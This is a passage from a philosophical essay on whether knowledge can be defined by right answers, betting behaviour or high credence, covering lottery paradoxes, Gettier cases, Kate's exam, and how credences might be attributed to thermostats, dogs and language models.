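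Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, argue that this is a general defect. Whether an agent should bet on A depends on her credence that A would be true if she bet on it, given that she has the opportunity to bet. This can differ from her credence in A. Someone who never gambles may be almost certain, and may be right, that she will place no bets today. Yet she would be foolish to bet on it at any odds, since placing the bet would make her lose.

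### Confidence without belief

Even if bets measured credence perfectly, high credence in a true claim might not be knowledge. Williamson imagines Lottie, who holds one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery with a single winner. She knows that her ticket has a 0.9999 chance of losing and bets accordingly, but she avoids forming a belief about whether it will lose. The ticket wins. Lottie was not mistaken about anything, because her belief about the chance was true. She would have been mistaken if she had believed that the ticket would lose, so she did not believe it, despite her high credence.

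Suppose her ticket loses. The claim that it would lose is then true, and she would have bet on it at 9,999 to 1, so the betting account with any lower threshold implies that she knew it. That is hard to accept if she didn't even believe it. She would have offered the same odds on every other ticket, so the account also implies that she knew of each of the 9,999 losing tickets that it would lose. Anyone who could combine those facts could name the winner, and Lottie can't.

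She can't combine them on the betting account because the threshold applies to each claim separately. The same problem arises with van Eijck's "betting belief", which requires only a probability above ½. If exactly one of three equally likely claims is true, a bettor should believe that it is the first or the second, and also that it is the second or the third, since each of these has a probability of 2/3. Together they imply that it is the second, which has a probability of only 1/3. Van Eijck accepts this in return for a clear treatment of lotteries. A higher threshold makes the problem rarer but does not remove it, as Dretske's example of two independent facts showed.

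If the required probability were 1, the conjunction of two propositions that met the requirement would also meet it, but Williamson argues that even a probability of 1 does not guarantee belief. His second character, Indira, knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. The probability of at least one tail is 1, and she bets accordingly, but she too refrains from believing that a tail will come up. If every toss lands heads, which is possible despite having probability 0, she has made no mistake.

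Jurors are a more ordinary example than infinite sequences of tosses. A juror may raise her probability of guilt as strong evidence comes in, but not conclude that the accused is guilty until she has heard the closing speeches. For Williamson, believing a claim outright means being disposed to rely on it as a premise when deciding what to do. Lottie relies on the premise that her ticket has a 0.9999 chance of losing, and that premise alone explains her bets. A long-odds bet can therefore show what an agent believes about the chance of something without showing that she believes it will happen.

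### Measuring credence and defining it

In "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek examine several attempts to explain credence, or degree of belief, through choice. De Finetti reduced it to betting behaviour, Richard Jeffrey used betting behaviour to measure it, and Ramsey and others analysed it through preferences and their role in decisions. Eriksson and Hájek argue that all of these accounts fail, and that we should treat credence as a basic concept that needs no definition in other terms.

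A Zen monk who has lost all preferences is a problem case for defining belief by bets. He still finds some things more likely than others, but he doesn't care whether he wins or loses a bet, so betting prices can't measure his credence. Betting for something other than money doesn't help, because he wants nothing. Defenders of a link between belief and preference usually appeal to other people. On their view, the monk's state may count as confidence in rain because it is the kind of state that leads people who do have preferences to take umbrellas. This keeps a connection between credence and choice, but it gives up the idea that his own bets determine what he believes.

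A more modest reply is that bets measure credence without defining it. Williamson roughly holds this view, treating betting behaviour as a moderately good guide to the credences of more or less rational agents who are willing to bet. Even when something distorts a person's bets, they can still be useful evidence of her credence if we can identify the distortion and correct for it. The formula for the employee at the failing firm makes such a correction, but we can use it only if we know how much more the money would matter to her.

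This reply gives up the betting account as a definition of knowledge. If the monk is watching rain fall outside his window, he surely knows that it is raining. He would not want to bet on it at any odds, so he fails the second condition. If we say that he passes because he is confident enough, whatever he would do about a bet, we have replaced the bet in the definition with his credence.

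## Knowledge as a state of probability, and which systems have one

The case of the monk at the window suggests defining knowledge as an inner state and treating answers and bets as its effects, which other things can block or exaggerate.

### Truth plus a high credence

The simplest way to do this is to replace the bet in the betting account with credence. An agent knows that φ if φ is true and the agent's credence in φ is at least t, where t is again a threshold close to 1.

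The main argument for this threshold view is that one state explains many kinds of behaviour. A navigator who is 99% sure that a headland lies north of a reef will draw it there, steer accordingly, tell anyone who asks and bet a moderate sum on it. The betting account defines knowledge by the bet alone, so it goes wrong whenever something interferes with betting. The threshold view also fits the Lockean thesis, which holds that believing something outright is rational exactly when a high enough credence in it is rational.

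Like the betting account, the threshold view doesn't address luck. It also doesn't help with Lottie and her lottery ticket, even if we stop measuring her credence by her bets. In Williamson's second version of the story, credences are real states of mind, and Lottie sets hers to match the known chances. Her credence that her ticket will lose is then 0.9999, but she still doesn't believe that it will lose.

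A defender could reply that Lottie does believe it, because belief in the everyday sense requires very little. Williamson discusses evidence for this from the philosophers John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre. Suppose a fan gives one team a 40% chance of winning the league and three others 20% each. If we ask which team she believes will win, she names the first, although she thinks it probably won't. Williamson answers that people also use "believe" for something much stronger, as when a preacher tells his congregation that they must believe that Jesus can save them. But if everyday belief can go with a credence of 0.4, we can't use the meaning of "belief" to set the threshold for knowledge.

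A more basic doubt is whether people have credences in most claims at all. In one of Williamson's examples, someone says before a race that number 7 has the best chance, but that they have no confidence he will win. That would be an odd remark if confidence were just probability. It is also hard to explain reasoning in terms of credences. Someone who learns "A or B" from one source and "not A" from another concludes B. But a credence of 0.8 in each premise only limits the credence in B to between 0.6 and 0.8. (A has a probability of 0.2, so B must supply at least 0.6 of the 0.8 for "A or B".) Williamson allows that unconscious processes in perception may work with probabilities, since they deal with a narrow range of possibilities. But if people lack credences in most claims, as he argues, the threshold view defines everyday knowledge by numbers they don't have.

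### Knowledge first

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson had turned the order of explanation round. He leaves knowledge undefined and uses it to define a kind of probability. A person's evidence is everything she knows, and the probability of a claim h on her evidence is

P(h | K),

where K is the conjunction of everything she knows. If h is one of those things, K already includes it, so its probability is 1.

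He argues for equating evidence with knowledge using the example of a woman watching a film in which someone draws balls from a bag and puts them back. Every ball so far has been red, and she concludes, correctly and with good reason, that the next one is red too. The hypothesis that it is black conflicts with her justified true belief but is consistent with her evidence, which covers only the draws she has seen. So justified true belief is not enough to make something part of her evidence; she has to know it.

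On Williamson's account, a probability of 1 can later fall, even though it looks like a breach of Cromwell's law. He calculates it from whatever the person knows at the time, so if misleading reports destroy her knowledge of an earlier draw, the claim about that draw drops out of K. She also need not stake everything she owns on a claim with probability 1. Probability on her evidence is different from her credence, and Williamson adds that a person's willingness to rely on a claim may shrink as the stakes rise. A probability of 1 doesn't guarantee knowledge either, as Indira's endless coin tosses show.

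This account of evidence is for people whose knowledge we can already identify. It won't help an inspector find out what a robot vacuum cleaner knows, because the probabilities have no values until the inspector has settled what it knows. But Williamson thinks very small children and animals without language can also have knowledge. They can combine information from several sources to decide what to do, and he regards acting on what one knows as the central case of intelligent life.

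### Knowing that rain is likely

We naturally say that a forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance knows that rain is likely, although she does not know that it will rain. The philosopher Sarah Moss takes this literally in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), arguing that a credence can be knowledge in the same way as a full belief.

Few people would deny that we can know facts about chances. Moss's proposal is radical, according to MacFarlane (2019) in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, because it treats the belief that snow is likely as simply having a high credence in snow, not as a belief about chances, how often it snows, or anybody's evidence. Moss describes the content of such a belief as a set of probability assignments, in this case all those that give snow a high probability. A person has the belief if her own credences belong to the set.

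Her main argument is that a credence, like a belief, can be justified without being knowledge. Suppose the organisers of a rodeo know that 60% of the audience climbed over the fence to avoid paying, and they sue one spectator, Elwood. A civil court requires only that a claim be more likely than not, and the figures justify a credence of 0.6 that Elwood climbed the fence. Yet it seems wrong to find against him. Moss thinks this is because the organisers don't know he is 60% likely to have done it, since they can't rule out that he is an exception to the general pattern. Luck can also keep a credence from being knowledge. Someone who reads "40% chance of rain" in last year's newspaper, thinking it is today's, may have the same credence as a careful forecaster without knowing what the forecaster knows.

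Probabilistic knowledge can also explain why some actions are irrational. In a review with the same title as the book, Easwaran (2018) gives the example of someone who knows that a restaurant is probably to the left. Walking right would be irrational, even though the person does not know that the restaurant is to the left.

Knowledge has to be true, and it is hard to say what would make "probably" true. If I toss a fair coin and don't look at it, I seem to know that it is 0.5 likely to have landed heads. But it landed either heads or tails. If it landed heads, then heads is not 0.5 likely, and the same holds if it landed tails. So it appears that I didn't know this after all. Moss replies that it is a confusion to treat being certain of "heads or tails" as being certain of heads or being certain of tails, and only the second would support the conclusion.

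MacFarlane accepts that reply but thinks a problem remains. When I look at the coin, I will come to know either that heads is certain or that tails is certain, and either one contradicts what I claim to know now. Both cannot be true, so I have to say now that my later self, with a better view of the coin, will believe something false. MacFarlane's solution is to make the truth of such claims relative to the information of whoever is assessing them, a step Moss rejects. There is also a practical problem for anyone testing a system, because although a chart can show whether the navigator is right about the headland, tomorrow's weather will not show whether rain was 70% likely.

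Moss is much stricter than the threshold view about plain facts. Easwaran explains that he strictly knows that Paris is the largest city in Europe only if his credences leave no possibility that London is larger, and he is not sure he can rule that out even after checking several sources. On Moss's view, we speak loosely when we say that he knows it, as we do when we say that a meeting starts at precisely 3:00. How close to certainty his credences must be for us to say this depends on the purposes of the conversation, so the threshold is part of how we talk about knowledge rather than part of its definition.

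### What gives a system its credences?

None of this shows how to recognise a credence in an unfamiliar machine. Flint considered probability theory as a definition of knowledge and found that it instead describes how to build a knower, which should start with some credences and revise them as evidence comes in. People acquire knowledge without following those rules exactly, and a program that nobody designed by hand may do the same. He compared using the theory as a definition to defining computation by the assembly instructions for one desktop computer.

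One answer is that a system has whatever credences and aims best explain its behaviour. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, defended this approach in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) and argued there that even a thermostat can have beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the corresponding method of prediction the intentional stance. We assume that the system is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a system really does have beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour this way over a wide range of cases.

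Chris Leong argued in a comment on Flint's first post that a collection of particles represents a fact only under some way of interpreting it, though we could look for the simplest interpretation that works. Flint agreed that knowledge depends on a goal, but asked whether there was really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artefact that any intelligent species could decode. Leong suggested scoring a decoder by how simple it is and how many important facts it recovers. This would distinguish the artefact from the rock, but someone has to decide which facts are important.

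The other answer is that a system has a credence only if something inside it represents the claim and functions as a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, connect the two answers to an old dispute about decision theory. Behaviourists in Savage's tradition treat credences as a mathematical summary of an agent's choices, while mentalists treat them as states of mind that help cause those choices. A summary of choices cannot cause them, so only the mentalist can say that the navigator steers south because she is 99% sure of the headland.

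Some positions fall in between. Easwaran points out that we can describe people by probabilities without expecting to find numbers written in their brains. But the description does require a body that interacts with its surroundings in certain ways. He says people come closer to fitting it than rocks do, and ravens closer than sunflowers.

### A rock, a thermostat and a dog

A rock has no credences under either answer. We could interpret it as wanting to stay where it is and believing that it is in the best possible place, but any other credences would fit its behaviour equally well, because nothing a rock does depends on a belief. Dennett considered a similar story about a lectern and objected that it adds nothing to what we could already predict. The marks on a rock's surface carry information, but nothing in the rock uses them.

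The two answers differ less about the thermostat than one might expect. McCarthy gave it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or all right) and the goal of keeping the room all right, but he admitted that we can understand a thermostat perfectly well without them. Dennett noted that the same mechanism, with different attachments, could control the level of water in a tank, so it is doubtful that its beliefs are about heat. The thermostat also has no degrees of confidence. It only switches the heating on or off, so its behaviour gives us no reason to assign it a credence of 0.6 that the room is cold rather than 0.99. If the threshold for knowledge is 0.95, whether the thermostat knows that the room is cold would depend on which figure we made up.

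Looking inside the thermostat gives a similar result. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, discuss three conditions that Jacqueline Harding proposed for a language model to represent a feature of a text. The model's internal state must carry information about the feature, the model must use that state, and the state must be able to misrepresent the feature. The metal strip in an old thermostat meets all three conditions for temperature. It bends as the room cools, it closes the switch, and a candle beside it will make it bend the wrong way. So the strip represents the temperature, but it cannot represent that the room is cold and the window is open, or that the room is probably cold. An account of credence needs states that combine in these ways.

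Dogs have a better claim to a state of probability. We can't learn much about a dog's credence from one hole, because we don't know how much the dog wants the bone. We can learn more by burying equal bones at equal depths, with a stronger scent at one spot, and seeing where the dog digs first. This is Savage's comparison with the same prize on both sides. It supports saying that the dog finds one place more likely than the other, but assigning it a credence of 0.976 would be false precision. Moss's theory allows for such a state, because she thinks an agent can know contents like "more likely here than there". A defender of representations would add that something in the dog's brain varies with the scent and guides the digging, which is very likely.

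### Language models

A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It gives every token (a word or part of a word) a probability of being the next one. So unlike the rock, the thermostat and the dog, it contains explicit probabilities. But these probabilities are about text, which leaves open whether the model has credences about the world.

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to these models generally mean it literally. Many of these researchers want to train honest models, and they distinguish a model's own confidence from figures it might produce by imitating a careful person. Keeling and Street think it is plausible but unproven that the models have such confidence. A model that can navigate a simulated building might have credences about where things are, or it might rely on patterns in language that don't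 require credences. They also argue that the usual ways of measuring confidence might fail even if the models had credences.

One method is to ask the model for a percentage. Because the program picks each token by weighted random choice, the same question can produce 95% one time and 80% the next. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report is unreliable. This is a minor objection, because people's reports also vary and we can ask the model many times.

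Asking many times is a method in its own right. If the model names the same film director in 95 out of 100 trials, researchers may infer a confidence of about 95%. But the user controls how the lottery works. A setting called temperature divides the model's raw scores x before it turns them into probabilities:

p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ e^(x_i/T)

Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the only likely answers, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at a temperature of 1. "Yes" is three times as likely as "No". Halving the temperature squares that ratio to nine, so "Yes" rises to 0.9. Doubling the temperature reduces the ratio to the square root of three, so "Yes" falls to about 0.63. Another common setting restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, and a strict enough limit makes the model say "Yes" every time. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, with no tokens left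 out. This removes the distortion, but they still see no explanation of why the frequencies should reveal a credence. At these settings, the frequencies of one-word answers approach the token probabilities, so we might as well read those directly.

To do that, we need a rule for getting from tokens to claims. Suppose we ask whether a certain man directed a film, and the model gives 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 to other affirmative words such as "sure", 0.20 to "No" and its equivalents, 0.12 to "probably" and 0.08 to irrelevant words. Keeling and Street consider three rules:

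- The probability of "Yes" alone gives a credence of 0.50, but there is no reason to leave out "sure".
- Adding up the affirmative words gives 0.60. The negative words add up to 0.20, so the credences for the claim and its denial total only 0.80.
- Dividing the affirmative total by the affirmative and negative totals together gives 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, but this ignores "probably", which is also a relevant answer.

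It isn't obvious how the rules should count the word "probably", since the word expresses one degree of confidence and the probability the model assigns to the word is another. Rewording the question can also change all the figures. These objections show that none of the rules can define a model's credence, though a rule could still be useful for measuring it if its errors turned out to be small.

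Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the language model. They note that we can offer it bets or a proper scoring rule, but we can't really pay it, and it may not care about money. In 2024 they also thought its behaviour gave an interpreter too little evidence. That has become less true as developers have connected models to tools and given them long tasks, though what a model does in such a task still depends heavily on its instructions. Researchers can, however, see every number in the network, change any of them and restart from exactly the same state, which nobody can do with a person.

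They propose four standards for an internal state that tags claims as true or false, or with a degree of confidence. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser extent.

- Accuracy: the tags are mostly right on matters where we would expect the model to have learnt the truth.
- Coherence: the tags roughly obey logic or the laws of probability, and they don't change when we rephrase a claim.
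- Uniformity: the same method of reading the tags works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the tags in working out what to write.

Accuracy alone is too weak because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any list of settled facts. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a program that judged from a model's internal state whether a sentence was true. It was right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not", so it had not been detecting truth. We can check coherence without knowing the answers. For example, the probabilities that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd must add up to 1. But coherence alone is also too weak, because "most Westerners believe this" can be nearly as coherent as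 "this is true".

Researchers can test whether a model uses a tag by changing the tag and seeing how the model's behavior changes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If researchers switch its tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false and it starts recommending a newspaper, the tag probably functioned as a belief. The test is harder when we don't know the model's goal, since a model that aims to deceive also benefits from having the facts right.

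Uniformity is the most doubtful of the four conditions for having beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that they include it to make a representation useful to us. A model might store information about cities and information about numbers in quite different forms and use both. If better instruments let us read both, the model's uniformity score would rise although nothing in the model had changed. The accuracy condition also makes it hard to credit a model with systematically false beliefs, though Herrmann and Levinstein hope to detect those once they have a method that works on true ones. The search for representations therefore still depends partly on interpretation, because the interpreter's needs help determine what counts as a belief.

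In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed something more ambitious, trying to build a system to log another system's beliefs, desires and subjective probabilities as they change. We could use such a log to answer Flint's question about the vacuum cleaner directly. But building it requires a theory of what makes an internal state a belief in one claim rather than another, and theories based on interpretation differ on this from those based on representation.

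### How far "agent-like" reaches

The commenter duck_master defined knowledge of theorems by answers and bets, but only for things sufficiently like agents. To decide whether a system qualifies, we have to interpret its behaviour before asking it anything. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Flint's post, thought this need for interpretation was the lesson of the whole problem. In his view, knowledge is part of the agent-like model we apply to a system, and how we should apply that model depends on the context and our own perspective.

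A thermostat shows a problem with this view. Someone who has never seen its wiring may find it helpful to think that it wants the room warm, while the engineer who designed it has no need to. It would be strange if whether the thermostat has beliefs depended on how much an observer knows about it. The problem is less pressing for a dog, because nobody can describe its brain well enough to make talk of beliefs and aims unnecessary.

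With a language model, it may be unclear which agent we are describing. The same network can be instructed to write as a geographer or as someone who insists that the earth is flat. Each character's answers make sense in terms of beliefs and aims, so an interpreter who has only the text could attribute a credence near 1 that the earth is round in one conversation and near 0 in the other. Researchers who look inside the network might find that it tags the claim as true in both conversations, and uses the tag to work out what a believer in a flat earth would deny. The interpreter and the researchers would then disagree about what the system knows, but both could be right, the interpreter about the character and the researchers about the network that produces it.

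## Cases on which the accounts disagree

The accounts of knowledge can also disagree about a case that involves only one person and one fact. For the epistemic-probability account, the threshold view gives the clearest verdicts.

### The examinee who thinks he is guessing

In "Knowledge—By Examples" (1966), the philosopher Colin Radford described Jean, a French Canadian who insists he knows no English history. A friend quizzes him anyway. Jean hesitates, needs prompting and is fairly sure his answers are wrong, but he gets five out of ten right, including the year Queen Elizabeth died, 1603. According to Ambardekar's *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*, Jean then supposes he learned the date in a Shakespeare course. Radford thought Jean knew the date because he remembered it.

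Jean gives the right answer, so he passes the simplest answering test. He fails the betting test because he would not bet on 1603 at long odds, and the probability test because his credence in it is low. He would probably fail Parikh's test too, because there he could reply "Not sure".

Chance is a poor explanation of Jean's score. If all ten questions had asked for a year within a known century, someone guessing at random would get five or more right about once in 40 million quizzes. But half his answers were wrong, so even a bystander who knew his record would refuse to bet on his next answer at 40 to 1. David Armstrong and other philosophers replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory of knowledge.

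Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, asked people who were not philosophers about a clearer case. Kate has memorised the date of Elizabeth's death and recited it to a friend a few hours before her exam. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, Kate panics, cannot recall the date, decides to guess and writes "1603". Thirty passers-by on a university campus said whether Kate knew that Elizabeth died in 1603, and another thirty said whether she believed it. In the first group, 87% said she knew it, but only 37% of the second group said she believed it.

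They tested four other stories in the same way. In one, a woman who has just watched a film about aliens that hatch in taps shouts at her friend not to turn on the tap. 83% said the woman knew that only water would come out, and 30% said she believed it. Across all five stories, the figures were 77% for knowledge and 41% for belief.

To test whether people avoid "believes" simply because "knows" is the stronger word, the researchers changed Kate's answer to 1613, so that she could not have known it. Only 27% then said that she believed her answer, so the low figure for belief doesn't seem to depend on her knowing the answer. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four further studies and argues that philosophers should stop assuming that knowledge requires belief.

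Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, replied that Kate does believe the date. She isn't consciously thinking that Elizabeth died in 1603, but people still believe that 7 + 5 = 12 when they aren't thinking about it, even in dreamless sleep. In this dispositional sense, a belief is information available to the mind. Kate still has the belief when panic keeps it from showing, just as a glass is still fragile when packaging keeps it from breaking.

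When asked both questions about Kate, 18 of 35 participants said that she knew but did not believe. Another group was then asked whether she still believed it, and was told that believing here meant having the date stored in memory, even if she could not retrieve it. In that group, 28 of 46 said that she both knew and believed.

That wording nearly supplies the answer, so a subtler version is better evidence. It adds Dave, who studied as hard as Kate but is asleep during the exam. Participants answered whether Dave believes the date before they answered about Kate. The question about Kate used the ordinary word "believe", yet 25 out of 53 now attributed both knowledge and belief to her, and only 10 attributed knowledge alone. People's verdicts therefore depend on which sense of "believe" they have in mind.

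This reply protects the claim that knowledge requires belief, but it doesn't help the betting account, because Kate's stored information will not make her accept a bet while she is panicking. A defender of the betting account could use the bets she would accept once calm, and a defender of the threshold view could use the credence she would then have. But both accounts would then measure the state Kate would be in if she were calm rather than her state during the panic.

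Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel prefer a distinction they find in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, on which knowing is a capacity to get things right and believing is a tendency to act in a certain way. A juggler may be able to juggle six balls even though most of her attempts fail. Similarly, Kate may have the capacity to produce the date without any steady tendency to rely on it. Bets at long odds test for that tendency, whereas one right answer can be evidence of the capacity.

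Ambardekar tries to describe a case of knowledge without even a dispositional belief. Saraswati has read that Elizabeth died in the year the "Father of New France" sailed to Canada, and that Samuel de Champlain sailed in 1603. She works out that Champlain is probably the "Father" but suspends judgement, because she cares more about avoiding error than about being right. With a minute left to answer, she writes "1603", though she might refuse to bet on it. Her conscious reasoning explains her answer, so we need not suppose that a hidden belief produced it. But the example depends on her evidence being just sufficient for knowledge, and anyone who thinks her caution is justified can deny that it is sufficient.

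### A losing lottery ticket

Saraswati answers correctly but might not bet. Lottie bet at long odds without believing that her ticket would lose, but lottery tickets are a problem even when the holder does believe it. Suppose a woman with one of 1,000 tickets in a fair lottery has a credence of 0.999 that hers will lose, and would bet on it at up to 999 to 1. The ticket loses. If the threshold is 0.999 or lower, the betting account and the threshold view imply that she knew it would lose, which most philosophers deny. On the answering account, whether she knew depends on whether she would say "It will lose" or only "It almost certainly will".

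A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem, because we can make the lottery larger. In a lottery with n tickets, the probability that a given ticket will lose is 1 − 1/n. This reaches a threshold t, for any t below 1, as soon as

n ≥ 1/(1 − t).

A threshold of 0.9999, for example, needs only 10,000 tickets.

Combining such beliefs causes another problem. In the lottery with 1,000 tickets, the probability that k named tickets will all lose is 1 − k/1000. If the threshold is 0.95, the woman can know that 50 named tickets will all lose, since that probability is exactly 0.95. She can also know that a 51st will lose. But even if both claims are true and she puts them together, she can't know that all 51 will lose, because the probability is 0.949. Henry Kyburg, the philosopher who raised the lottery problem in 1961, accepted that we may be entitled to each of several claims without being entitled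 to their conjunction.

Ordinary knowledge has the same problem. Suppose a surveyor charts 1,000 depths, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being right. The probability that all are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If they are all right, the threshold view implies that she knows every depth, yet she should bet that the chart contains a mistake. Setting the threshold at 1 would remove the conflict, but she would then know none of the depths.

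No fixed probability threshold for knowledge fits ordinary judgements about lotteries. Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number correctly 99% of the time and otherwise prints one of the 999 wrong numbers at random. If it reports that ticket 345 won, the probability that this is true is 0.99, and most people would say that a reader who trusts the report, when it is correct, knows which ticket won. But someone who holds one of the 1,000 tickets does not know before the draw that it will lose, although the probability is 0.999. Any threshold high enough to imply that the ticket holder lacks knowledge would also imply that the reader does.

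### Belief as a best guess

Some philosophers now treat belief as much weaker than confidence, and as an answer to a particular question. *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief* (Jovićević 2025) gives a formal model of this idea. Suppose a marble is drawn at random from an urn with 45 blue marbles, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow. A person asked what colour it is can reasonably say "I think it's blue". The same person, if asked whether it is blue or not, should say "I think it isn't", because the possible answers have changed even though the probabilities haven't.

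In the model, an answer wins if it is more than t times as probable as each rival at the same level of detail. The person believes the most detailed answer that wins, along with whatever follows from it. The number t measures caution. With t = 1, blue wins, because 45 is more than 30. With t = 1.6, blue would need more than 48, so the person has to consider less detailed answers. The model compares pairs of colours that are next to each other in order of probability:

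- blue or green: 75
- green or red: 45
- red or yellow: 25

Since 75 is more than 1.6 × 45 = 72, the cautious person believes that the marble is blue or green.

In the lottery case, the model makes the woman's beliefs depend on the question. If the question is which ticket will win, every answer ties with others at the same level of detail, so she believes only that one of the tickets will win. If the question is whether her own ticket will win, she believes that it won't. Beliefs about a single question always combine, because they all follow from the same answer. The belief that ticket 1 will lose and the belief that ticket 2 will lose may answer different questions, so she may be unable to combine them.

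Kate might give 1603 a probability of only 0.2, but if every other year has less, it is her best guess at the year, and on Jovićević's model with t = 1 she believes that Elizabeth died then. If the question were whether or not Elizabeth died in 1603, Kate would believe that Elizabeth did not. When Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel asked whether Kate "thought" that Elizabeth died in 1603, 77% said yes, about twice as many as for "believed", although an independent repetition of the study got only 50%. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suspect that some people took "think" to mean "guess". If so, ordinary speakers don't always use "believe" as weakly as Jovićević's model does.

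Counting weak belief as belief makes it easier to say that knowledge requires belief, but the other conditions on knowledge must then rule out nearly all the cases that aren't knowledge. A person who correctly guesses that the marble is blue doesn't know that it is, so knowledge requires more than a right answer. One suggestion is that the answer must also be safe to act on.

### Should she bet at any odds?

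In "Knowledge and Action" (2008), John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley argued that when a choice depends on whether a claim is true, it is appropriate to treat the claim as a reason for acting if and only if one knows it. This explains what is wrong with selling a lottery ticket for a penny on the grounds that it will lose. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize, each ticket is worth $5 on average, and the seller does not know that hers will lose.

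Now consider the navigator, who is 99% sure that the headland lies north of the reef. She is right, and most people would say that she knows it. Someone offers her a bet that pays $1 if she is right and costs her $1 million if she is wrong. (Assume that the offer itself tells her nothing about the headland.) If she may treat the headland's position as given, the only possible result is that she wins $1, so she should accept. But her expected result is

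0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000,000 = −$9,999.01,

so she should refuse. By Hawthorne and Stanley's principle, she does not know where the headland is, at least while she is considering this bet.

Stanley accepts that knowledge can depend on the stakes. On this view, the navigator can know where the headland is when she plans an ordinary voyage and not know it when someone offers her the bet, although her memory and evidence are the same. The threshold then varies, because it has to be high enough for the decisions she faces, and this bet requires a credence of at least 1,000,000/1,000,001.

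In *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) defends a version that depends on a person's inquiries, meaning the questions they are or should be trying to settle. In his example, Ragnar can walk to work or take the bus. Walking is worth 5 to him if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, while the bus is worth 4 if it stays dry and 3 if it rains. If the probability of rain is 0.4, the bus is better because its average value is 3.6, compared with 3 for walking. Weatherson argues that anyone who knows that a possibility does not obtain may leave it out of the decision, so if Ragnar knows that it will stay dry, he may compare only 5 with 4, which favors walking.

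He supports this principle with a standard problem about two ice cream sellers who choose places on a beach with five positions. A seller sells more at position 3 than at position 2 unless the rival is at position 1. A seller always sells less at position 1 than at position 2, so a sensible rival won't choose position 1. A seller who knows that the rival is sensible can ignore that possibility and reject position 2. Weatherson thinks this ordinary reasoning would be a mistake if knowledge did not let people exclude possibilities.

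High probability explains the example just as well. A seller at position 3 sells one more ice cream than a seller at position 2 if the rival is anywhere but position 1, and one fewer if the rival is there, so position 3 is better on average whenever the probability that the rival is at position 1 is below ½. Giving that possibility a small probability therefore leads to the same right answer as excluding it.

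Weatherson also argues that nobody can take every possibility into account. Someone planning a party around the next Super Bowl can include a column for each of the 32 teams that might win. A further column for "none of these teams" would cover both a cancelled season, which would ruin the party, and a new team's surprise victory, which might improve it, so there is no sensible value to put in that column. This is a good reason to think that practical reasoning has to leave some possibilities out, but it doesn't establish that knowledge is what permits leaving them out.

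Opponents deny that knowing a claim is always enough for acting on it. In "Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning" (2008), the philosopher Jessica Brown describes a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning and now checks the notes before removing the diseased kidney. A student asks if the surgeon doesn't already know which kidney it is. A nurse replies that of course she knows, but that removing the wrong one would be terrible. If the nurse is right, the surgeon knows which kidney is diseased even though the stakes are high, but she should still check before operating.

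On this view, the navigator knows where the headland is and should refuse the bet because of the 1% chance that she is wrong. The view avoids the odd result that someone could destroy her knowledge by offering her a bet and restore it by withdrawing the offer. However, she has to say something like "I know it's north of the reef, but it might not be", which sounds close to a contradiction.

Whichever side is right, being willing to act on a claim is not enough to know it. Williamson points out that engineers rely on Newton's mechanics because it is accurate enough for their purposes, although they know it is strictly false. If someone relied on a claim in this way and it turned out to be exactly true, they could not say they had known it all along.

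### Right by accident

The philosopher Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time, say three o'clock. The man has no reason to doubt the clock, so he would say that it is three and bet on it at 40 to 1, and his credence is 0.99. All three accounts imply that he knows the time, but hardly anyone would agree. Examples like this and the one about the travellers and the mirage are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who published two in "Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?" (1963).

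One way to repair the answer account, along the lines of Parikh's condition, is to require right answers in similar situations too. The man fails this requirement because he would still have said it was three if he had looked ten minutes later. The stopped clock is right for only two of the 1,440 minutes in a day. The betting account can use the same repair, since he would have placed the same bet ten minutes later and lost. The information account needs no repair here because the clock's face never changes and therefore carries 0 bits about the time.

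The repair depends on which situations count as similar. A commuter who passes the stopped clock at three every afternoon would get the time right every day, but she doesn't know the time either. To exclude her, the similar situations must include ones where she passes at a different time, not just on a different day.

The result also depends on how many of the answers must be right. The ticket holder's prediction would fail in one draw out of 1,000. If a single failure rules out knowledge, she doesn't know that her ticket will lose, but the newspaper reader doesn't know who won either, unless we say that a misprint would make the situation too different to count. If a few failures are allowed, the reader knows, but so, again, does the ticket holder. The repair gives more support to the view that Kate knows, since she would give the right date on almost any calmer day, than to the view that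 Jean does, since he gets half his answers wrong.

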